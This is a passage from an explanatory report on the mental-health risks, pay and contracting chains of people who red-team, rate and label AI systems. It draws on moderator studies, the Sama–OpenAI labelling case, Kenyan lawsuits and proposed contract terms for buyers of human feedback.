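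The link between this work and psychological harm rests largely on comparisons with other jobs. American veterans who had killed in war had more PTSD symptoms than other veterans, even after researchers accounted for how much violence each had seen. Slaughterhouse workers have higher rates of depression and anxiety. Some actors who played depressed or dying patients for medical trainees began to notice the symptoms in themselves. In a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, people showed physical signs of stress when they gave electric shocks to a learner they knew was not real. The reaction was weaker, but still present, when the learner communicated only by text.

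None of these comparisons fits very well. Soldiers and slaughterhouse workers actually kill, which red-teamers do not. The virtual learner was the victim of the shocks, whereas a chatbot is more like the red-teamer's accomplice, and stress during an experiment is very different from lasting injury. The actors are the closest match because they also spend hours speaking as someone else, but Pendse and colleagues cite individual cases, which can't show how common the problem is.

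Interviews provide more direct evidence. *AURA* (2024), by Zhang, Amores and colleagues, describes a red-teamer who read white supremacist blogs to learn how people there use language, then shared this with the team. The paper also reports that the better people were at getting harmful output from a model, the worse they could feel about themselves.

If Pendse and colleagues are right, automation can remove one risk and leave the other. When a model writes the attacks, nobody has to role-play the ex-husband and think up his messages, but someone may still have to read the replies. Using a model to grade the replies removes much of that reading, but anyone who writes the attacks still has to play the attacker.

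### What researchers have measured

Gauthier and colleagues, psychologists at the University of Washington, made the most careful measurements. They surveyed 166 moderators recruited through contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. In the Seattle area, they also studied 19 moderators and 26 data labellers or technical-support workers who didn't expect to see disturbing material.

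Everyone filled in standard questionnaires. The depression questionnaire runs from 0 to 27, and a score of 10 or more counts as probable depression. The PTSD questionnaire has a similar cut-off. In Seattle, trained interviewers also made diagnoses.

| Measure | Moderators abroad (166) | US moderators (19) | US comparison workers (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable PTSD, by questionnaire | 25.9% | 26.3% | 15.4% |
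| Probable depression, by questionnaire | 48.5% | 42.1% | 30.8% |
| Headaches, stomach trouble and similar, moderate or worse | 68.7% | 89.5% | 50.0% |
| Hazardous drinking | 18.3% | 10.5% | 38.5% |
| Current PTSD, by interview | no interviews | 1 person | nobody |
| Current mood disorder, by interview | no interviews | 3 people | nobody |
| Major depression at some time in their lives, by interview | no interviews | 11 people | 7 people |

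A high score on a questionnaire is a good reason to see a doctor, but it isn't a diagnosis. Five of the US moderators scored above the cut-off for PTSD, and the interviewers diagnosed it in one. Gauthier and colleagues compare the moderators' rates with those in the general population, where at most about 10% of people have depression in a given year. The comparison workers are a better baseline because they filled in the same questionnaire. Nearly a third of them scored above the cut-off for depression. The differences in self-reported PTSD and depression between the two US groups were small enough to be due to chance.

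The interviewers' ratings of PTSD symptoms differed much more, with a d of 1.50. This statistic measures the gap between two averages in standard deviations, which describe how widely the scores spread:

d = (moderators' average − comparison workers' average) / standard deviation

Researchers usually call a d above 0.8 large, but the averages here were 5.6 for moderators and 0.04 for comparison workers on a scale from 0 to 80, so the typical moderator had mild symptoms. The interview's rules also seem to explain much of the gap, because interviewers rated symptoms only in people with a qualifying trauma. All 19 moderators had seen material at work that might qualify, but only one comparison worker had, and that person scored 1. Counting the other 25 as zeros would give the published average of 0.04. On the questionnaire, 17 comparison workers reported a trauma of some kind, and their symptoms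 averaged 15.9 points, compared with 17.0 for the moderators who reported one. The d of 1.50 is therefore decent evidence that moderators have some symptoms connected with their work, but poor evidence that they are far more traumatised than people in similar jobs.

Gauthier and colleagues also report that the US moderators were about eight times as likely as the comparison group to have a current mood disorder, but this estimate is based on three moderators with a disorder and none in the comparison group. Three months later, the groups no longer differed in depression or mood disorders, although the gap in interviewer-rated PTSD symptoms remained.

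Nobody assessed these workers before they took the job, so some of the 11 moderators with a history of major depression may have had it before they started. The study could also understate the harm, because it left out anyone who had quit after becoming ill. Part of it took place during the pandemic, and customer support is itself stressful. Gauthier and colleagues accept that they haven't shown that moderation causes illness.

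The researchers conclude that their findings strongly implicate how the work is organised, as well as the amount of disturbing material. The evidence for this is mixed. Moderators who thought less of their workplace's culture had more symptoms of depression in both samples, but depressed people may simply judge their workplace more harshly. None of the workplace measures predicted PTSD or depression three months later. The strongest predictor was how often people had thoughts such as "I'm a loser", which is close to a symptom of depression.

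Two papers give different figures for a 2024 survey of moderators by Spence and colleagues. Pendse and colleagues report that 93.1% of 188 moderators had moderate to severe distress, while Gauthier and colleagues report that 53% of 167 moderators had a clinical level of distress. Different cut-offs could explain the percentages, and different exclusions could explain the sample sizes, but both sets of figures need checking against the original survey before anyone quotes them. Both papers report that moderators who saw distressing material more often were more distressed.

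Very little of this research concerns red-teamers. For *AURA*, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 67 people who moderated content, labelled data or red-teamed AI models, and interviewed 22. Only nine of those surveyed and seven of those interviewed did any red-teaming. On average, the 67 described their sleep as fair to good and said that nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare. But some were struggling. One could no longer watch films or listen to stories involving violence against children, and another called the work "scarring my brain for money". Pendse and colleagues cite *AURA* as evidence that red-teamers have nightmares, intrusive thoughts and symptoms of PTSD, but *AURA* doesn't attribute most of those accounts to red-teamers.

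Zhang and colleagues later showed a list of eleven challenges to 14 content workers, and moral injury was among the three that participants agreed with least. This result counts against the theory more for moderators and data labellers than for people who have to play the attacker, because only one of the 14 gave AI testing as a role.

Anthropic's 2022 red-teaming study seems to suggest the opposite. The company measured the well-being of the crowdworkers who attacked its models, and according to Pendse and colleagues, they felt positively about the work. But these were different people doing different jobs. Anthropic's crowdworkers did separate tasks on a text-only model, while most people in the *AURA* survey spent 30 to 40 hours a week on content work, often with images and video. Crowdworkers who hated the task could also have left, in which case the study would have missed their answers.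 Interviewers who ask about a job's challenges will also hear more about them. And someone can enjoy outwitting a chatbot but later feel ashamed of what it wrote, which a rating of the task may miss.

Microsoft has some connection to nearly all the recent research on this subject. It funded the study by Gauthier and colleagues but had no role in the design or analysis. Jina Suh, a Microsoft researcher, co-wrote *AURA*, *When Testing AI Tests Us* and two studies of warnings for workers. These ties are no reason to distrust the results, but independent replication would be welcome.

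### Before anyone accepts the work

The surest protection is not to show people material they don't need to see. A developer can have an attacker model write the worst prompts and ask people to read only a small sample of the replies, though if a grader screens the replies first, the sample will contain a higher proportion of unsafe ones. It can also give red-teamers a prepared list of prompts. One red-teamer in *AURA* found it reassuring that somebody else had written the words. But someone who only runs prepared prompts is unlikely to find what the diabetes nurse found. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Gauthier and colleagues tested whether reducing exposure leaves fewer people ill.

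Testers and raters should know what they will see before they accept the work. On crowdsourcing platforms such as Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk, whether they do depends largely on the task designer. In *Locating Risk*, Qian, Shaw and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 task designers, 16 from industry and seven from universities, about work such as labelling hate speech or writing attacks on a model. The designers' warnings ranged from full descriptions of the content to the word "toxicity" in a list of keywords.

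Some designers failed to disclose the risk because they guessed how much workers could tolerate. One assumed that anybody who uses the internet is already used to hateful material, while another had the research team agree on a threshold for each type of content. Others worried that warnings would deter workers and delay the project. Several thought a warning might bias the answers, for example by making raters' reactions to a slur less spontaneous. One designer did not use Prolific's filter for workers who had agreed to see sensitive material, because the study needed people who would still react to it.

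Designers also faced few consequences for giving no warning. One said his company had guidelines but no penalty for ignoring them. The academics all said ethics boards had exempted their projects from the stricter rules for research on people. Feedback from workers might have corrected some of this, but one designer had stopped collecting it, believing workers exaggerate. Another learned how bad a task was only when a worker wrote that it had given him PTSD.

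The fear that warnings will spoil the data is reasonable for a few experiments, but it is a weak excuse for not warning raters in ordinary labelling. A rater who is trying not to read a conversation won't label it well. Designers in the same study had noticed that workers without a proper warning gave short, vague answers, and some believed that honest descriptions attracted more careful workers.

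In *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025), Qian, Suh and colleagues asked 15 task designers, 11 crowdworkers and three platform representatives to help design better warnings. The participants discussed a plain "sensitive" label, a label naming the type and format of the content, and a fuller warning with examples and a severity scale. Workers generally wanted to know what the material would contain. A platform executive suggested giving the odds of seeing a certain kind of harm, such as 1 in 100. The "sensitive" label did badly, partly because people disagreed about what it meant. One designer took it to mean private information about the workers, and another thought of the warnings before films on Netflix.

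A useful notice for the suicide tests might be this one, which takes less than a minute to read: "The material is text only. About one conversation in three mentions suicide or self-harm, some in detail. You will write as the patient in half of them. You can skip anything or stop, and we will pay you for the time you have worked."

Such warnings are still only a proposal. Qian and colleagues asked people what they wanted and did not test whether the warnings prevented distress. They cite research on social media in which some warnings made people more anxious beforehand, especially people with a history of trauma. Workers also may not know their own limits. One realised only after seeing a violent fight that tasks showing injuries were unbearable. Informed consent is the stronger argument for warnings, because people are entitled to know what they are agreeing to even if knowing doesn't make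 them feel better.

A warning isn't much use to people who can't afford to act on it. One designer in *Locating Risk* told workers that they could leave at any time without harm, but anyone who left early lost the pay. Because there was no way to skip the worst parts, a worker in *Worker Discretion Advised* finished a task that had become very stressful. Workers and some designers suggested paying for the part already done, and the platform executive suggested letting people swap harmful questions for a larger number of harmless ones. A developer with its own red-teamers can similarly let them refuse the suicide tests without losing shifts or a good performance review. These ideas also come from design sessions, not trials.

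Letting raters refuse tasks freely can affect the results. If everyone who finds the suicide conversations upsetting drops out, the remaining raters may be unusually tolerant and pass replies that would hurt a patient. The developer should count the refusals and, if there are many, have a few willing people with relevant experience check a sample of the labels rather than make refusal harder.

### During the work

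A daily limit on distressing material is probably the most obvious safeguard, but research hasn't yet shown where to set it. Gauthier and colleagues found no clear link between hours of exposure and symptoms, but most of their moderators spent two to four hours a day on such material, perhaps because employers already capped it, so we can't infer from the study what eight hours would do. In *AURA*, people who worked longer without a break slept worse, though the correlation of 0.43 leaves most of the variation in sleep unexplained. Red-teamers typically worked for an hour and a half at a stretch, compared with three and a half hours for the whole group.

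Two to four hours a day is therefore a sensible upper limit to start from, though it can't be called safe, since many moderators within that range had symptoms. The developer also has to reduce its targets to match, because a three-hour limit helps less if people have to read six hours' worth of conversations in that time. Some content workers in *AURA* felt pressure to work long hours because managers measured their productivity by time or by the number of items.

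Softening pictures and sound has more research behind it. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier studies of greyscale images, blurring, hidden faces, muted audio and playing Tetris straight after viewing. Those studies mainly covered images and video, so they offer little to a red-teamer who works with text. In *AURA*, Zhang and colleagues only asked people how useful they found such tools. People rated controls for the speed of video and audio highest, at 4.1 out of 5, and those with longer unbroken exposure valued blurring and hidden faces more.

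Many people didn't have these tools or didn't use them. About three in ten had no way to turn off video, and 24 of the 67 could turn it off but never did. Leaving a filter off isn't necessarily careless, because a blurred picture can hide the detail that decides whether it breaks a rule. One moderator looked at unfiltered images because the context mattered. It seems best to show the softened version first and let people reveal more when they need to.

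Rotation means moving people to other work before the distressing material wears them down. Pendse and colleagues propose giving red-teamers a variety of projects, an idea they take from a study of social workers who lost some of their compassion when all their cases were alike. Gauthier and colleagues suggest moderators may sometimes need weeks or months on something else. They also call for trials of different workloads and schedules. Until somebody runs them, rotation remains a plausible proposal. It won't help much if a red-teamer moves from material about suicide to material about child abuse, and it spreads the material over more people without reducing the total.

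Rotation can also conflict with good measurement. Raters matched to the group under attack, as in STAR, may catch more hate speech, but matching means that Black women, for example, read abuse of Black women all day. A red-teamer in *AURA* wanted a diverse team but warned that repeatedly seeing offensive material about one's own group could have a long-term effect. A developer that matches raters should use them for the cases where their judgement matters most, limit how many cases each person reads, and leave the obvious ones to a grader or other raters.

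### After a session and after the job

Actors have two routines for leaving a part behind. In de-roling, they do something that reminds them who they are apart from the character. In debriefing, they talk with others about how it felt to play the part. Pendse and colleagues suggest that red-teamers could do the same, for example by keeping a separate computer profile for attacks and by meeting to discuss their feelings as well as their methods. The red-teamer who played the ex-husband could log out of that profile, say aloud that the messages were the character's and not her own, and talk for ten minutes with a colleague who had done the same work.

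Debriefing is cheap and unlikely to do harm if it is voluntary, but Pendse and colleagues propose it by analogy, without evidence from a trial. One red-teamer in *AURA* valued group therapy because the others had had similar experiences. Among the moderators abroad, those who had told fewer people about their job had more symptoms. This may be because talking helps, or because people who feel worse talk less, and the link was not clear in the small US sample. Confidentiality agreements can make such conversations harder.

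Some people will need more support than a colleague can give. All 67 people in the *AURA* survey said they could get professional support such as therapy, and 48 had used it, including five of the nine red-teamers. But this support can be restricted in practice. One interviewee said the well-being sessions were not for contractors' staff. Another found therapy at work a waste of time because she was not allowed to discuss problems from outside it, although someone who sleeps badly can't easily separate those from problems at work.

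Gauthier and colleagues cite good evidence for treating depression and PTSD by helping people question their negative thoughts. That evidence comes from patients who aren't testers or raters, so it isn't yet known how well the treatment works for people who go back to the same material the next morning. Gauthier and colleagues also want workers to get feedback on their own distress that the employer can't trace to them. People are more likely to admit they are struggling if their manager won't find out.

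Follow-up after the job is the least developed step. Gauthier and colleagues call for research that follows workers from their first day until they leave, which would also supply the missing baseline. Meanwhile, a developer could have an outside clinician give each red-teamer the depression and PTSD questionnaires before her first session, every three months, and again some months after she leaves. The clinician would offer help to anyone whose scores rose and give the developer only group results. With a team of 12, those results would be too uncertain to prove much, but several companies could pool theirs.

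### Signs that the protection is failing

Workers often show signs of strain before anyone complains. Task designers noticed short answers and people who disappeared halfway through. Gauthier and colleagues suggest watching for slower reactions, lower efficiency, and attempts to escape stress through drink, drugs or endless video games. Pendse and colleagues borrow a checklist from conflict journalism that covers changes in behaviour, emotions, physical health and beliefs about whether the work is worthwhile. Each sign could have an innocent explanation, so a manager should look into it before drawing conclusions.

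| Sign | What may have gone wrong | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| A rater's answers become short and vague | She is trying not to read the material | The instructions are unclear |
| People leave halfway through or stop replying to messages | The warning understated the content | They found better work |
| Nobody ever skips an item | Workers expect a penalty | The items are mild |
| Few people use the counselling | They don't trust it, have no time for it or are not eligible | Few people need it |
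| A rater starts to pass severe material | She has become hardened to it | The marking rule has changed |
| A red-teamer feels disgusted with herself after a successful attack | The role-play is causing moral injury | It was a bad day, and the feeling passes |
| Someone sleeps badly, drinks more or misses deadlines | The exposure is too heavy or the rest too short | She has trouble outside work |

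Companies can easily use these signs against the people they are supposed to protect. Crowdsourcing platforms already rate workers on the quality of their answers, and workers with low ratings can lose future tasks. A rater who gives vague answers because the suicide conversations upset her may therefore lose work, and the next rater will hide her distress better. Managers can usually respond without knowing who is affected. If five of the 12 people on one task slow down in the same week, the developer can pause the task, check the warning and the daily limit, and offer everyone a break.

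## Finding out who bears the costs

A developer can offer tired raters a break only if it knows who they are. The company behind the health chatbot may buy its ratings from a contractor that hires through a staffing firm. Its staff may then not know what the rater who reads the suicide conversations earns or whether she could have refused them, and the contractor's invoice won't show either. To find out, someone has to trace the work through the contractor and the staffing firm to the rater, asking about pay and the right to refuse at each step.

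### Following the work to the worker

Google hires GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of Hitachi, for rating work. GlobalLogic employs some raters itself and gets others from at least seven staffing firms. These details come from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of American data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity (announced in Alphabet Workers Union, 2025). People who rate the same answers can work on quite different terms, because the staffing firms often hire people as temps, who get no paid holidays, or as independent contractors, who get no paid time off, even when ill.

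*How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) cites a count by the Dutch research centre SOMO of almost 500 companies that collect or label data for AI. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 intermediaries for this work. Some intermediaries employ their workers. Others, such as Outlier, owned by the data company Scale AI, run platforms that pay independent contractors by the task.

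Workers often can't tell which company their work is ultimately for. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) ("Their new job is to teach AI to replace them"), apparently a translation of an English feature, follows Katya, a writer who found work through Mercor, which recruits specialists. She wrote questions for a chatbot, ideal answers and criteria for marking answers. Managers referred to the company that wanted this work only as "the client". Two days after she started, they paused the project, and a few days later they cancelled it.

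At each link, whoever is tracing the work should ask:

- What does the worker take home, and for which hours does nobody pay her?
- Who sets her speed, and what happens if she is slow?
- What did she know about the material before she accepted?
- If she refuses some of it, does she lose other work?
- Who pays for her health care, and does it end with the job?
- What does her confidentiality agreement forbid, and may she complain to the client?

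A contractor can answer all of these questions with a policy document, but payslips, task logs, workers' contracts and conversations with workers without a manager present are better evidence.

### The labellers behind ChatGPT's filter

Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, followed one such chain for TIME, using interviews with four workers and hundreds of pages of internal documents and payslips. In November 2021 OpenAI began sending tens of thousands of text passages to Sama, an outsourcing company based in San Francisco with offices in Nairobi. Some passages described murder, self-harm or the sexual abuse of children. About three dozen people labelled them, and OpenAI used the labels to train a filter that it later built into ChatGPT. This work was separate from the Facebook moderation Sama was also doing in Nairobi at the time.

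OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour. The labellers took home between $1.32 and $2, or 11% to 16% of that. Sama gave a higher range, $1.46 to $3.74, and said the $12.50 also had to cover premises, benefits, team leaders and quality checks. Those are real costs, but even on Sama's figures a labeller received at most 30% of what OpenAI paid. For comparison, the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was then $1.52 an hour.

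Sama and its workers also disagreed about speed. Three workers said they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama put the number at 70. At 250, a labeller has about two minutes for a passage that may exceed 1,000 words, compared with nearly eight minutes at 70. OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets, but a client can still check the pace by dividing the labels it receives by the hours on the invoice.

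All four workers said counselling was rare and unhelpful because of the pressure to produce. Sama replied that licensed therapists were available at any time for individual and group sessions. OpenAI said it had understood that workers could opt out without penalty and that their exposure would be limited. OpenAI left pay and mental health care to Sama, so it depended on Sama to tell it whether either was adequate.

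The work ended in early 2022, eight months ahead of schedule, after Sama had started collecting violent and sexual images for OpenAI in a separate pilot. Sama said OpenAI had mentioned illegal image categories only after the pilot began. OpenAI called this a miscommunication and said it had never wanted such images. Four employees said their managers had also blamed the early end on publicity around a TIME story about Sama's work for Facebook.

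Most of the labellers moved to lower-paid tasks and lost a monthly bonus of about $70, which had added about 40% to a junior labeller's basic pay. Others lost their jobs. One worker recalled that when managers explained that they wanted to spare staff such material, the staff answered that "it was a way to provide for our families".

### What different groups earn

Since then, demand has grown for specialists who can write and mark difficult tasks. AFP reports rates for biologists, programmers and Malay speakers on Outlier. At the other end of the market, Kamau, a Sama annotator in Nairobi, labelled images, video, text and sound for Meta's AI. He spoke under a false name for Diario de León's *La cara oculta de la IA de Meta*. The best wage figure for India concerns platform moderation and comes from a 2023 Guardian report on Hyderabad, which Privacy International's *Content moderators struggle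 with working conditions* summarises.

| Group | Kind of work | Reported pay | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers whom Mercor recruits | AI training and evaluation | From $45 an hour in one advert | A project can end within days |
| Specialists on Outlier | AI training and evaluation | $30–50 an hour | Some tasks pay nothing if time runs out |
| American data workers, 2025 | Mostly rating AI or search results, some moderation | Median of $15 an hour | Only 30% get paid while they wait for tasks |
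| Kamau at Sama, Nairobi, 2026 | AI training | Just under €250 a month before tax | Contracts shrank from a year to one or two months |
| Sama's labellers for OpenAI, 2021–22 | Training a safety filter | $1.32–2 an hour after tax | The work ended eight months early |
| Moderators in Hyderabad, 2023 | Platform moderation | Less than £8 a day | Wellness coaches did little beyond moving them to a milder queue for a while |

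The table's rows mix advertised rates, wages before tax and take-home pay, and prices differ between Nairobi and California. Still, the specialists' rates are at least 15 times those listed for OpenAI's labellers. AFP also reports that Remotasks, another Scale AI company, paid about one US cent for tasks that could take hours, though it is unclear how typical that was.

The table omits developers' own salaried red-teamers. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6 Astra doesn't give their number or terms, so anyone comparing those terms with a contractor's has to ask. The nearest comparison comes from platform moderation. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) found that moderators employed directly by the platforms in Britain and the United States generally had good psychological support when they needed it. Moderators for TikTok at a contractor in Turkey had to use their "wellness breaks"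 to see the psychologist. Joan Kinyua, who leads the Data Labelers' Association in Kenya, told Arends that if she worked directly for Meta she would be well paid and protected.

The American figures come from 160 people who answered a survey that the Alphabet Workers Union and TechEquity circulated on social media and through worker networks. Workers with a grievance were probably more likely to reply, and a union that is trying to recruit has an interest in the result. Some of the figures also conflict, such as the share of independent contractors, which is 23% in one place and 19% in another. The 87% said to "regularly" get tasks they aren't trained for include people who get them once a month. About 46% said it happened at least several times a week.

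The survey is more useful for showing how an hourly rate can mislead. The median respondent worked 29 paid hours a week at $15 an hour, or $435. If she also spent eight unpaid hours waiting at her computer, as about a quarter of respondents did, her real wage was $11.76 an hour. Unpaid training and qualification tests lower it further. More than half of respondents said they weren't paid for the tests, and passing one doesn't guarantee work. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes a remote worker in Europe who said he had spent two hours preparing for a project that never started.

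A former Outlier worker described "adversarial probing" tasks with a two-hour limit, where anyone who failed to break the model in time got no pay. If the rate is $30 an hour and 60% of sessions succeed, the red-teamer earns an average of $18 an hour. If the developer then fixes the weaknesses and only 10% succeed, she earns $3. Her pay falls as the model gets safer, and she has a strong incentive to repeat an easy trick instead of spending two hours on something new. A planner who buys attacks on these terms will probably get narrow coverage.

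Poor conditions for raters can also harm users. More than half of the respondents with a target time per task said it was often too short to do the task accurately. One rater had recently caught a model recommending ginkgo for tardive dyskinesia, a movement disorder, and called the recommendation completely false. A colleague with five minutes and no knowledge of the condition could easily approve the same answer. The health chatbot's developer should therefore care how much time raters have to check answers, even if it doesn't care about the other terms of their contracts.

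### Refusing the work and talking about it

Seven in ten American respondents said their employer had asked them to sign a consent form for sensitive material. Most could opt out or move to another project, but 11% said they would lose their job if they didn't sign. A rater at Telus, another contractor, said that without the sensitive tasks there might be no work. A signature is weak evidence of consent when refusing could mean losing work. A buyer can learn more by comparing how much work people get in the month before and the month after they refuse a task.

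Only 23% of respondents had health insurance through their employer, 62% said their employer offered no mental health support, and just 1% had a limit on time spent with sensitive material. In the Associated Press' *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026), Sama says it offered unlimited mental health support and paid four times the local minimum wage, and Meta says it requires its contractors to pay above the industry standard and provide trained practitioners on site. The moderators suing both companies dispute that the support was adequate.

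Confidentiality agreements make such disputes harder to settle. Raters told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that they can't describe their work in job applications, let alone complain about it in public. In February 2026 Swedish newspapers reported that Sama's workers were watching intimate video from Meta's smart glasses. A worker told Arends that managers then searched for the people who had talked and threatened to "deal with" them. In April Meta ended its contract with Sama, and Sama laid off 1,108 people. PressAfrik's *IA au Kenya* reports that some staff blamed the suspected leakers for the lost jobs. According to Diario de León, Meta said it ended the contract because Sama didn't meet its standards.

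Some secrecy is legitimate, because the people in the videos had a right to privacy and publishing a working jailbreak helps attackers. But neither reason justifies secrecy about pay, hours or the quality of counselling. A confidentiality agreement can protect the material and still let workers talk about their working conditions.

### When the tester belongs to the group under attack

Some members of a team can also be exposed to more abuse than others for the same pay. In the STAR project, raters from the group under attack marked more hate speech as rule-breaking than other raters did, so a developer has good reason to recruit them. Suppose a team of 12 includes two Black women and has to label 600 conversations full of abuse aimed at Black women. Each rater would read 50 if the developer divided them equally, but if the two Black women were given them all, each would read 300 conversations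 attacking her own group. A red-teamer in the same position may also have to write abuse like this.

Language has a similar effect. The Associated Press reports that the Facebook moderators in Nairobi came from several African countries and screened posts from across the continent. A moderator Sama hired for his language presumably saw a lot of violence from his own country, perhaps from places where he had family.

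Personal experience can make someone both a better judge and easier to hurt. One American rater said she always signed up for sensitive tasks because she had worked as a victims' advocate and knew how to deal with them, but that they sometimes made her lose faith in humanity. Another, who has complex PTSD, said the material made her problems worse and that she kept quiet for fear of losing the job. A rater who has survived a suicide attempt may notice a cold or dangerous reply that others would approve, but she shouldn't have to disclose her history to be excused from the task.

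The STAR figures describe the labels raters produced, not how the work affected the raters. A developer can measure both in one study by randomly assigning the same conversations to matched and unmatched raters and asking each group how distressed they are before and after the work. Comparing the two groups' labels and changes in distress would then show whether better detection came with extra distress. Here too, small teams would have to pool their results.

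Pay should reflect what these testers contribute. If a developer pays a biologist $50 an hour for knowing biology, it is hard to see why a rater recruited for her knowledge of racism should get the general rate of $15. She should also be able to decline tasks that involve abuse of her own group without losing her other work, so that being hired for her identity doesn't oblige her to take them.

### Whether automation relieves these workers

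Having models write the attacks and grade the replies can spare people disturbing material, but it may reduce their total pay more than their exposure. In the earlier grading example, 353 of the 10,000 answers were unsafe. At one answer a minute and $15 an hour, people who read every answer earn $2,500 in total. If a model grader screens the answers first and people read only the 800 it flags, they earn $200 and still read 318 unsafe answers. Their pay per unsafe answer falls from about $7 to 63 cents.

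If they instead read a random hundred of the flagged answers, they see fewer unsafe ones, about 40, but earn only $25. Raters therefore lose income either way unless the developer finds them other work or pays more for the harder material. A contractor that keeps the same hourly rate after introducing a grader in effect pays less for each distressing item.

This arithmetic doesn't show how many jobs automation has removed. Sama's layoffs in 2026 followed the loss of a client, and its decision to stop labelling for OpenAI in 2022 wasn't due to automation either, so neither is evidence that models have replaced raters. The 2022 case shows that a decision to end workers' exposure to the material can also end their income. In the American survey, 36% of respondents believed they were training AI to replace their own jobs, and 52% believed they were training it to replace other people's. A rater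 working on Google projects had rated AI tasks that were about rating AI tasks. Another senior rater thought AI could never replace her skills. These opinions are informed, but we can't tell from them how many jobs will be lost.

The work is also moving to different people. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, many of them writing the detailed marking criteria that automated training and evaluation need. A Nairobi annotator can't easily move into these jobs. Kamau, for example, gave up a degree in medical laboratory science because he couldn't afford it. Automation can also create new chores. A technical writer at the consultancy Accenture said her team spends about a quarter of its day on client complaints about errors, many of which turn out to come from the AI tool.

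Workers often want to keep the job but see it improve. Before he joined Sama, Kamau earned about 7,000 shillings a month as a security guard. Sama paid him nearly five times as much, and he could move into a home of his own. Many American raters value working remotely at hours they choose, especially those who are ill, disabled or caring for someone. Of the respondents, 34% reported a disability. The Week's *The Indian women trawling the worst of the internet to train AI* reports that rating chatbots' answers can give women in rural India some independence, but that much of what they have to read is violent or abusive. The article calls this work moderation, though much of it is AI training.

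A developer that plans to automate for its workers' sake should ask them first. They might rather work shorter shifts for the same pay, or handle a mix of severe and ordinary material, than lose the contract.

### Courts, parliament and unions

The main legal dispute in Kenya concerns Facebook moderators, not AI raters, but it may decide whether a client is legally responsible for workers its contractor employs. Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, sued Sama and Meta in May 2022, and about 185 others brought a second case in 2023. The moderators allege poor pay, unfair dismissal and psychological harm. Meta argued that it had no operations in Kenya and didn't employ them. TRT World's *Meta can be sued over poor working conditions* reports that the Court of Appeal ruled in September 2024 that the cases could go ahead, but refused to make the companies keep paying the moderators in the meantime.

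The moderators want $1.6 billion, but progress has been slow. In April 2026 the labour court ordered a Meta director to appear for cross-examination, according to allAfrica's *Kenya*. This was a procedural step, although the report's headline says that the court backed the moderators. Radio Generation's *184 former Facebook moderators take Meta labour dispute to court* (2026) reports that the larger case was before the court again on 19 October.

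Business Day's *Inside Kenya's hidden deals with Big Tech* (2026) describes a bill, published less than two months after the appeal ruling, that includes rules on who is responsible for outsourced workers. President William Ruto said Sama had approached him about its legal troubles, and he promised that "nobody will take you to court again". The National Assembly passed the bill on 19 August 2026, and in late September it was awaiting his assent. According to Internazionale's *Accordi poco trasparenti tra Nairobi e le big tech* (2026), it would make contractors such as Sama answerable to the workers and in effect free the client from liability.

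Kenyan business groups argued that responsibility should largely stay with the outsourcing company. This has some merit, since the contractor hires the workers and runs the office, and a single responsible employer is easier to identify. But clients can control a lot from a distance. A Sama worker told Arends that Meta's own system tracked her productivity and bathroom breaks, and that Meta emptied the task queues on the night the Swedish story came out. A contractor can't compensate workers for a decision like that if the client was its main source of income. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Oversight Lab, an African human rights group, called for compensation, investigations and tighter rules for outsourcing.

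Workers have also organised. Former moderators formed the African Content Moderators Union, and the Data Labelers Association, which represents people who do AI work, has been signing up members in Nairobi, as 404 Media's *AI Is African Intelligence* describes. In the United States, workers have sued Scale AI over unpaid wages, their status as contractors and exposure to traumatic content. In 2023, raters who test Google's search results won a pay rise from as little as $10 an hour to $14. A year later, Accenture staff who work on Google's help pages got a collective agreement that provides 30 days' notice of layoffs and six weeks' severance, and bans software that monitors keystrokes. Neither group did red-teaming, but both bargained successfully while working through contractors.

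### What a buyer can require

A developer that buys human feedback can write most of these protections into its contract without waiting for a court, and it already holds much of the data it needs to check that they are being followed.

| Term in the contract | How a breach is likely to show |
|---|---|
| The contractor names every subcontractor | A rater's payslip comes from a firm that isn't on the list |
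| Workers take home a stated minimum for all hours, including waiting, training and tests | Pay divided by logged hours falls short, or the logs contain no waiting time |
| Red-teamers get paid for their time whether or not an attack works | Failed sessions are missing from the payroll, and the findings all use the same trick |
| Each item has a minimum reading time | Labels arrive faster than anyone could read the text |
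| Workers get written notice of the content, and a new notice when it changes | Refusals jump after a change in the instructions |
| Refusing material doesn't reduce other work | People who refuse get fewer tasks the following month |
| Health care continues for a fixed period after the job | Nobody who has left has ever used it |
| Confidentiality covers the material, not pay or conditions, and workers may contact the buyer | The buyer first hears about a problem from a journalist |
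| The buyer gives notice and pays severance if it ends the work | The task queue empties overnight |

The last term binds the buyer, which may be why it is easy to leave out. The other terms cost less than they might seem to. Marking every answer in the fasting test takes 31 hours, so raising the raters' pay from $15 to $30 an hour would add $465 for each version of the chatbot, plus whatever the contractor charges on top.

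Audits help if the buyer doesn't rely on the contractor to choose who is interviewed. In 2022 Meta said it regularly commissioned independent audits of its partners, according to openDemocracy's *Facebook lawsuit in Kenya could affect Big Tech accountability across Africa*. Fairwork, a project that rates employers of online and outsourced workers, later gave Sama three points out of ten. Meta's audits and Fairwork's rating may have measured different things, but outsiders can't compare them unless Meta publishes what its auditors asked and found.

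Normally, only the two companies that sign a contract can enforce it, so if the buyer is content with cheap labels, the raters can't do much about a breach. The buyer should therefore agree to pay any wages the contractor fails to pay, and the contract should let the raters claim them directly.

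## Deciding what developers should standardise

A contract binds only the companies that sign it. The health chatbot's developer can pay raters for their waiting time, limit their exposure to distressing material and give outside testers a month, while a rival does none of this and releases its chatbot sooner. The rival can also publish a high score on an easier test, making it hard for a hospital choosing between the two chatbots to tell which is safer. This is the usual argument for having all developers test in the same way, and its strength depends on what they would have to share.

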